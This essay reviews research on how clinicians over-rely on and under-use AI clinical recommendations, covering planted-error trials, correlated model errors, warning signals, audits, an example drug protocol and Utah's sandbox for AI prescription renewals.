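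Researchers measure over-reliance (accepting wrong recommendations) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right ones). In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 vignettes each, 10 with right recommendations and 11 with wrong ones. The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true rate of over-reliance may be slightly higher and that of under-reliance slightly lower.

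Accepting advice is not quite the same as being influenced by it, since a doctor may accept a recommendation that she would have chosen anyway. To measure influence, researchers ask for her decision before and after she sees the advice. If the decision is a number, such as a dose, they can calculate the weight she gave the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, the software recommends 0.20, and she settles on 0.15. She moved halfway toward the recommendation, so the weight she gave it is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1.

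The formula gives erratic results when the advice is close to the doctor's own dose, and no result when they are identical. It also measures only what fraction of the way the doctor moved toward the advice, so it doesn't measure how much she changed the dose. If the software had recommended a dangerous 0.60 and the doctor had moved to 0.35, the weight would again be 0.5, but she would have raised the dose by 0.25 instead of 0.05.

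### Catching dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues used both measures in their simulated intensive care ward in London. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. For each patient, the doctor examined a mannequin, read the chart and monitor, and could question a nurse played by a researcher. The doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the software's recommendation, and then chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

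The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves rather than using real software. Each doctor received six, four safe and two unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to greatly increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate for unsafe recommendations as 92%, which generously counts requests for a senior colleague's opinion as rejections. Asking for help doesn't itself stop a dose, although a senior doctor would probably have stopped most of these doses. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead without help, and about 6 if every request for help had led a senior doctor to stop the dose.

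Doctors asked for a second opinion after 57% of unsafe recommendations and 36% of safe ones. Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for one more often than their more experienced colleagues (70% versus 28%), but the two groups did not differ detectably in how often they stopped unsafe advice.

The weight of advice is less reassuring, because it did not differ detectably between safe and unsafe recommendations. Unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, so a similar weight can mean a larger change. On average, doctors shifted vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, though they shifted fluid doses more after safe advice. A doctor can therefore refuse an unsafe dose and still move towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, which would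 have limited the harm.

Eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the doctors, showed that they looked at the software's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not spend more time on its explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. They had examined the patient only minutes earlier, so they may not have needed to look again. But it seems likely that many spotted the unsafe doses simply because the numbers looked odd. Doctors can catch an extreme dose this way, but not an ordinary-looking dose that happens to be wrong for the patient.

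The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk doctors out of a correct decision. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to do so. Nearly all the doctors kept to their decisions, but two junior doctors who had planned to stop an unsafe dose allowed it.

### Errors that look plausible

Many wrong recommendations are harder to spot than a huge dose of vasopressor. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested advice about antidepressants, where several drugs are often reasonable and a wrong choice can look much like a right one. They ran the experiment in 2019, before LLM chatbots, and simulated the software's output.

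The participants were 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each chose an antidepressant for the patients in 17 vignettes, five without advice and twelve with it. A third of the advice was wrong. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a poorer choice under clinical guidelines. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each vignette as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and each participant's score was the specialists' most common rating of the drug they chose.

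| Who chose the drug | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with right advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Simulated software alone | 0.667 |

Wrong advice made clinicians' choices significantly worse, while right advice made no statistically significant difference. Right advice was twice as common, but wrong advice changed scores about twice as much, so clinicians scored about the same with the software (0.356) as without it (0.357). They were about equally confident in every condition, so they apparently did not notice when the advice had made their choices worse. They scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a short list of features from the patient's history that supposedly supported it.

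Errors can be even harder to notice in an LLM's fluent text. The clearest test so far concerns diagnosis rather than treatment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half were offered its actual suggestions, and the other half were offered versions in which the investigators had planted errors for three of the six cases.

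According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

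However, the trial had no group working without AI. The comparison group received good suggestions, so the 14-point gap is between doctors given good advice and doctors given bad advice. The harm from bad advice compared with working alone was probably smaller. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but bad advice clearly still affected the doctors who took it.

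### How treatment decisions hide a false label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover an AI system's mistakes by seeing what happens to their patients. In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

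The labels were false. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the best policy was to treat everyone. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, withholding it led to about 22 fewer recoveries per 100 patients labelled less sensitive, and about 5 fewer per 100 labelled highly sensitive.

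At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups of patients, but their average ratings were 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest. The physicians had seen evidence that the labels were wrong, but their decisions had made it hard to recognise. The table shows the expected results for ten physicians who treated patients at roughly these rates.

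| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 189 of 270 (70%) | 119 of 170 (70%) |
| Recovered without the drug | 6 of 30 (20%) | 26 of 130 (20%) |
| All who recovered | 195 of 300 (65%) | 145 of 300 (48%) |

More patients get better in the group labelled more sensitive (65% against 48%) only because the physician gives the drug to more of them. If she notices only these overall rates, she will conclude that the label is right. To find the error, she has to compare the treated patients in each group, who get better at the same rate. She could not make that comparison if she followed the label strictly and treated nobody in the group labelled less sensitive. Consistent with this explanation, physicians who treated more of the patients labelled less sensitive also rated the drug as more effective for them, although this correlation does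 not prove causation.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 0.

A shortage of evidence explains only part of this. A typical physician left only six or seven of the highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to show clearly how often people recovered without the drug. But the same physician left about 19 of the less sensitive patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which should have raised serious doubts about the drug. Vinas and colleagues point to a known tendency to credit a treatment when both the treatment and recovery are common. A doctor who often gives a drug for an illness that usually clears up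 by itself will see many patients take it and get better.

Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been deferring sensibly rather than failing to learn. The disease and the drug were unfamiliar, they were not told whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification. This is a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after 60 outcomes, especially as they had been told that the drug was unproven. In a hospital, doctors would also know each patient's history and could examine them, so the size of the effect may differ. But they seldom get such quick and complete feedback on their decisions, so a false label would be harder to discover.

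### Whether it matters that the advice comes from software

Researchers often describe such results as automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong advice from a person has the same effect. If so, trials that offer only AI advice cannot show that the errors occur because the advice is automated. To test that, researchers would need to give people identical advice and change only its apparent source.

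*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how accurate and inaccurate advice affected doctors' diagnoses from chest X-rays. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants were told that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate, and the label made no detectable difference to their diagnoses.

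A more recent randomised study of internal medicine faculty had similar results, according to *Bioengineer.org*'s news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). The doctors rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This suggests that doctors have no special attraction or aversion to AI advice, but it doesn't show that they judged the advice well, because doctors who accepted everything would also treat both sources alike.

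Zwaan and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the cause. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using false labels not attributed to AI. People generally appear to accept plausible suggestions, whether or not they come from AI. The practical risk still differs, because a colleague comments on a few difficult cases, while software can generate suggestions for every patient.

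Clinicians' opinions of AI are also a poor guide to whether they follow it. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much. Choudhury and colleagues' participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff over-rely on a system should track their decisions instead of asking how much they trust it.

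### Right advice that goes unused

Several experiments with planted errors contain stronger evidence of under-reliance than of over-reliance, although the errors draw attention to over-reliance. In the antidepressant experiment, when the recommendation was right, clinicians scored 0.384 on average, only 0.027 higher than without advice. They would have scored 1 if they had always followed the right recommendations, so right advice produced about 4% of the improvement it could have.

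Compared with an ideal clinician, who would follow all eight right recommendations and ignore all four wrong ones, the average participant lost about 4.9 points by not following right advice and about 0.2 points through the influence of wrong advice. However, the score measures agreement with five specialists from the north-eastern United States, and a drug they rated as merely fair might have suited the patient well. A dangerous drug could also do far more harm than the scale reflects. Even so, a hospital that worried only about over-reliance would have overlooked most of the lost benefit in this experiment.

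Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning scored lower, although they were more confident and rated the advice as more helpful. Those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. Jacobs and colleagues did not test why. These clinicians may have known how often such systems fail, or people who overestimate their knowledge of machine learning may also overestimate their knowledge of antidepressants.

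In a 2024 trial of diagnosis, doctors using an LLM also scored lower than the LLM did alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors worked through up to six vignettes, half of the doctors with an LLM and half with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* reports that the model, ChatGPT Plus, scored more than 92% on its own.

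The investigators suggest that the model may have done so well by itself because of the prompts they wrote for it. If so, many doctors never saw answers of that quality, rather than reading and rejecting them. Under-reliance can therefore begin before a doctor reads any advice. In the trial in Pakistan, roughly three in ten doctors did not consult the suggestions, so they avoided the planted errors but also went without help in the other cases.

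The Kenyan trial offers some support for these findings in real patient care. Clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of red alerts, although reviewers considered most of the advice sound.

A simple explanation for doctors ignoring good advice from software is that people give anyone else's advice less weight than their own opinion, as earlier research cited by Gaube and colleagues found. Another is that experts dislike advice from algorithms. The medical reference service epocrates reports that this aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise, but it does not fit well with the experiments in which doctors treated AI and human advice alike.

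Some rejections of safe advice do no harm, because the doctor's own choice is just as good. In the ward, doctors with the same information about a patient chose very different doses before seeing any advice. The 29% is therefore an upper limit on how often they rejected safe advice without a good reason.

### Why doctors in the ward caught more errors

The ward doctors rejected far more wrong advice than the participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study, but they also rejected more right advice, so they may simply have been more suspicious. Odds ratios can help separate suspicion from skill. The ward doctors' odds of rejecting unsafe advice were about 12 times their odds of rejecting safe advice. In the other study, the odds of rejecting wrong advice were about 5 times those of rejecting right advice. The ward doctors therefore also seem to have been better at telling right advice from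 wrong, at least for the errors they faced.

This is most likely because those errors were so large. A doctor who has just chosen her own dose can see at once that the recommended one is several times higher. A poor choice of antidepressant is harder to recognise, and nothing in the individual patient shows that a label of drug sensitivity is false. In the X-ray experiment, too, inaccurate advice did particular damage when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lung, where doctors are known to miss things.

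Expertise probably helped too, since the ward doctors were making a decision from their daily work, whereas most of Choudhury and colleagues' participants were nurses, who do not usually diagnose or prescribe. With X-rays, 28% of radiologists followed the inaccurate advice both times they received it, compared with 42% of the other doctors. But expertise was not enough in the antidepressant experiment, where wrong advice made clinicians' choices worse even though most of them were psychiatrists with years of experience prescribing these drugs.

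Gaube and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that some radiologists are much more gullible than others. They call the 28% of radiologists who followed both pieces of inaccurate advice "susceptible", and another 28% rejected both. But each radiologist saw only two such cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each piece of inaccurate advice, about 25% would still follow both and 25% would reject both.

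Feedback does not explain the difference. The ward doctors were never told whether the advice was right, whereas Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every vignette and added or deducted points. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, yet trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session. Learning that one recommendation was wrong may not help much with the next if it concerns a different illness. Vinas and colleagues' physicians faced the same error 60 times, but they saw only recoveries and had to work out what these implied about the label.

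The ward experiment also encouraged caution in ways the others did not. Festor and colleagues told doctors that researchers had tested the software on past records but never on new patients. They asked for the doctor's own doses before showing the advice, imposed no time limit, and then asked directly whether the doctor would stop the recommendation. That last question is a reminder that the advice might be dangerous. An intensive care doctor with several sick patients and a hospital-approved system would get no such reminder unless someone built it into the work.

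## Arranging the work so that errors are caught

A clinic can build such a reminder into the work by choosing whether clinicians see the software's advice before or after making their own plan, what the screen shows beside the advice, when the software may interrupt, and how staff learn to use it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of diagnosis. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, of which only three concerned prescribing and two took place in real care. A clinic that applies these findings to treatment should therefore check that they hold there.

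### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A doctor who decides before seeing an AI's advice cannot be swayed by it, which seems a good reason to have her decide first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six diagnostic vignettes and used a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first, while 43 wrote their own answers first and could then revise them.

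| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who decided first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 participants who decided before seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a treatment decision, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Jackson and colleagues found one other study of order, which also favoured showing the AI's analysis first.

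These results don't settle the matter, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI scored higher than the unaided clinicians, so anything that pulled them towards its answer tended to raise their scores. With a worse system, it would have lowered them. Even with this system, among clinicians who decided first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and rose in 52.

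The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. Clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and 3% when the AI did. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

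It is better to send the software the case without the doctor's plan, and to withhold its answer until she has recorded hers, so that the two opinions stay independent. This order may reduce accuracy slightly if the software is much better than she is, but it also leaves a record of what she would have done alone, which the clinic will need later to measure reliance on the software. Showing the advice first makes sense for decisions where good evidence already shows that the software does better than the clinicians who will use it.

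### Warnings from other models

Clinicians cannot check every recommendation with equal care, so it would help to know which ones to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six diagnostic vignettes, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be small, and the trial cannot show which cue produced it.

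According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three raters was the same model that had supplied the recommendation.

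A second model can help flag errors before anyone knows the right answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), for example, measures the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer, and treats a very improbable answer as a likely error. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they will choose the same wrong option on about 0.3 questions, and the second model will give a different answer on nearly all of the first model's ten errors. If instead they are both wrong on the same six questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, they will agree on a wrong answer 3.6 times in 100, about ten times as often. A warning triggered by disagreement will then miss more than a third of the first model's errors.

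*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so they may be less useful as checks on one another.

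Different models also make the same mistakes on medical tests. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested models from five companies, which answered 97.7% of questions correctly. On each of the five questions that more than one model got wrong, those models all chose the same wrong option. Five questions is a small sample, but *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of three models were unanimously wrong on 5.9% of radiology questions.

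Asking one model repeatedly is no safer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from a small model. When all eight agreed from the start, they were wrong on 13.4% of medical exam questions and 79.0% of expert-level ones. Agreement among several models can also mislead when they have all read the same documents. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* reports that 34 models agreed more after reading identical evidence, and warns that this does not make their answers more valid. If the shared document is an outdated guideline, all the models may repeat its advice.

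The traffic light would probably miss a larger share of errors in a hospital than it did in the trial. People planted the trial's errors, so the models rating the advice had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. But they may make the same mistakes that other LLMs make unprompted.

A reassuring signal from the AI can also mislead when a treatment decision has no single right answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that most models gave nearly the same decision every time, and that how much a model varied was almost unrelated to how much physicians disagreed about the case. A model's consistency therefore doesn't show that the choice is clear, or that the patient's wishes wouldn't change it.

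A different kind of check is likely to catch more errors than a second LLM. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) found that two LLM-based systems misclassified almost the same patients (a correlation of 0.87), whereas the errors of LLMs and conventional statistical models were only weakly correlated (0.17 or less). For a drug decision, a good option is an ordinary program that compares the order with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. Wang and colleagues instead searched for evidence against a unanimous answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong, but most wrong answers did not change.

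### Explanations and visible working

Explanations might help clinicians spot bad advice, but they can also make it more persuasive. Jackson and colleagues' review included 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 found benefits and 22 found extra mental effort or over-reliance, so some must have found both.

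Giving clinicians something specific to check probably matters more than simply giving them an explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to software when its advice is harder to verify. A line showing that the software used a kidney test from last March takes seconds to check and may expose a mistake. A fluent paragraph of reasoning takes longer to check and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the clinical concepts they cited in support.

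Some newer systems are agentic, meaning that they choose and use tools such as guideline searches and clinical calculators, and may display each step. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged such a system, OpenAI's o3, on 315 cases. They preferred its visible reasoning to that of the same model without tools in 84% of cases. But in 49 of the roughly 205 cases that the agentic system got wrong (23.9%), the physicians ranked its answer first among three systems' answers, which the study counts as over-reliance.

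The 23.9% figure is weak evidence of how often physicians would follow bad advice. Nobody acted on those answers, physicians had to rank one of the three first even if all were wrong, and random ranking would have put a wrong answer first about a third of the time. Of the 154 agentic answers they ranked first, 49 (32%) were wrong, which is a more useful figure. Even though physicians could see the working, the answers they preferred still needed checking. The system was right in only 35% of these difficult cases, and newer systems may do better.

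### Interrupting alerts and advice on request

An alert that interrupts clinicians can warn them of a problem they don't suspect. But when most alerts are false, clinicians start to dismiss them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. Strong and colleagues report that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work, while less intrusive alerts made it easier for hospitals to adopt a system. These observations come from a mixed group of studies, few of which measured what happened to patients.

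A less sensitive alarm can catch more errors than a more sensitive one, because it produces far fewer alerts and clinicians read a larger share of them. For example, clinicians might read 90% of the alerts from the less sensitive alarm but only half of those from the more sensitive one.

| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for dangerous prescriptions | 9 | 7 |
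| Alerts for safe prescriptions | 99 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 26% |
| Dangerous prescriptions whose alerts clinicians read | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The reading rates are invented, and a clinic should measure its own before choosing a setting. If it chose by the software's sensitivity alone, it would pick the worse setting in this example.

Advice on request doesn't cause this fatigue, but it helps only clinicians who ask. A doctor who has never heard of an interaction between two drugs has no reason to look it up. It is sensible to interrupt clinicians only for serious dangers they can still prevent, and to make all other advice available on request.

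Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than as neutral information. Neutral wording such as "Potassium is 5.9 today" leaves the doctor to decide whether to stop a drug that raises potassium, which seems safer when the software's advice is often wrong. A direct instruction suits a well-established rule, such as not giving a drug to someone with a severe allergy to it.

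### Training

Training is the easiest measure to introduce, but it is not enough on its own. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Physicians in the traffic-light trial had at least 10 hours of instruction, but the cues still improved their scores, so the training had not prevented all their errors. Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and that knowing more about AI had either no effect on their decisions or a harmful one.

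Strong and colleagues are more positive about training that covers a particular tool, its explanations and its uncertainty. Studies that provided such training reported better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. The two reviews may not conflict, because a general course that teaches clinicians that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell them which mistakes to look for in a particular system, or with which patients.

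Showing staff only a system's successes may do harm. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A clinic should therefore include the system's known errors in its training cases and tell staff immediately whether they caught each one.

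### What to watch after launch

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect after launch, but a low rate can mean either that the system is good or that nobody is paying attention. The table compares two invented clinics.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones that clinicians override | 18 | 10 |
| Right ones that clinicians override | 32 | 40 |
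| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong ones that clinicians follow | 2 | 190 |

If clinicians override 5% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, they are no better than chance at choosing which to override. To detect this, a clinic has to calculate the override rate separately for right and wrong recommendations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) makes this separation for 46 physicians who answered questions with and without an LLM. When the physicians were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, presumably because the LLM was right in most of the disagreements. To calculate these figures, a clinic has to record each doctor's plan before the doctor sees the AI's recommendation.

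In real care, someone has to judge whether the advice was right. Reviewers should do this without knowing what the clinician chose or how the patient fared, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable choice look careless. They also need to review advice that clinicians followed. If clinic B reviewed only overrides, it would examine 50 cases and miss all 190 patients who received the wrong treatment on the software's advice. In a random sample of 50 followed recommendations from each clinic, reviewers could expect to find about 10 wrong ones in clinic B and probably none in clinic A.

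A clinic should also rerun its own test cases, including the most dangerous ones, before each update, even if the company has changed only the system's instructions or search method. Wind and colleagues compared 34 models in six set-ups, such as answering from memory or after searching reference articles. The set-up explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model family explained only 8%. The clinic should track dangerous errors as well as accuracy, because an update can increase both. Replacing a simple search with a more elaborate one raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but it also raised high-risk errors from 9.6% to 10.3% of questions and confident dangerous errors from 5.7% to 8.0%.

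Performance can also drift without any change to the software, for instance because the clinic begins to see older patients or local bacteria become resistant to a common antibiotic. Only 6 of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review proposed monitoring for drift. Regular audits can detect it, though small audits give noisy results. Suppose 2% of recommendations are normally wrong, and reviewers check 100 a month and investigate if they find five or more errors. Even if the error rate stays at 2%, they will investigate about once every 20 months. If it triples to 6%, they have about a 72% chance of investigating in the first month.

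Clinicians who checked the AI's advice carefully in the first month may also stop checking after a long run of good advice. Only one study in Jackson and colleagues' review followed clinicians' use of AI over time. A clinic should therefore repeat the split of overrides regularly and compare the results with those from the first months.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use good software for years may become worse at working without it. In the best-known evidence, a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after several Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, their doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it than they had before. Critics replied that the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some or all of the fall.

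Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from choosing a drug. Strong and colleagues found that researchers had rarely raised loss of skill and had not systematically tested for it by following clinicians over time, so there is little basis for saying how quickly prescribing skills would fade, if at all. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes loss of skill as a long-term risk caused by clinicians having fewer chances to practise. If that is right, having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice offers some protection, because they still practise making the decision for every patient.

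How much a lost skill matters depends on what the clinic needs it for. Doctors who become slower at calculating doses in their heads can use a calculator, but those who can no longer recognise a tenfold overdose have lost the ability that makes their review of the software worthwhile. A clinic can test for this by giving staff a few vignettes without AI before launch, as a baseline, and similar ones each year.

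### A protocol for one drug decision

Yan and colleagues describe a 24-year-old woman in an emergency department with a regular pulse of 194, a blood pressure of 104/70 and poorly controlled asthma. Massaging the artery in her neck has not slowed her heart. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first drug for this rhythm, which can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The agentic system noticed the asthma, searched a guideline and recommended verapamil, the correct answer. A department that used such software for this decision could adopt a protocol along these lines, once its own specialists had set the clinical limits:

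1. Use the software only for stable adults with this type of rhythm. If the patient is in shock or losing consciousness, treat her at once without waiting for advice.
2. The doctor records her own choice of drug and dose, and whether the patient has asthma, heart failure or other heart medicines. Suppose she enters adenosine and asthma. The software receives the patient's facts but not the doctor's choice.
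3. A separate program with fixed rules checks both plans. It interrupts only for a listed danger, such as adenosine with asthma, or verapamil with heart failure or a recent beta-blocker. Here it stops the adenosine, and it would do so even if the software had recommended it too.
4. The screen then shows the software's drug and dose, the facts it used with their dates, and the guideline passage. It shows no confidence colour unless the department has tested one on its own cases.
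5. If the two plans agree and no rule applies, the doctor confirms the heart tracing and proceeds. If they differ, she looks for the fact that explains why, which here is the asthma. If she can't find one within two minutes, she calls a senior doctor, who hears the case before hearing either plan.
6. After checking the blood pressure and current medicines again, she gives 5 to 10 mg of verapamil into a vein over at least two minutes. A nurse watches the blood pressure and heart rhythm throughout.
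7. The system saves both plans, the drug given, the reason for any override and the software version.
8. Each month, a pharmacist and an emergency doctor review every override and 20 randomly chosen recommendations that doctors followed, without seeing who proposed which drug. They suspend the advice if the software has recommended a listed danger, and rerun the department's test cases before anyone changes the model, its instructions or its guidelines.

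## Letting a system decide without a clinician

A doctor still makes every final decision in that protocol. Utah is testing whether software can renew a clinician's prescription on its own. State law reserves this decision for licensed professionals, so Doctronic, the company behind the software, needed Utah to suspend the rule. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can do that for a limited time while a company tests a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

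### What the software may renew

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 permitted drugs range from vitamin D and antihistamines to antidepressants and blood thinners, and exclude injectables. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft.

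To renew a prescription, a patient pays $4, proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. She then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it is working, its side effects, her other medications and any changes in her health. If her answers fit the software's guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.

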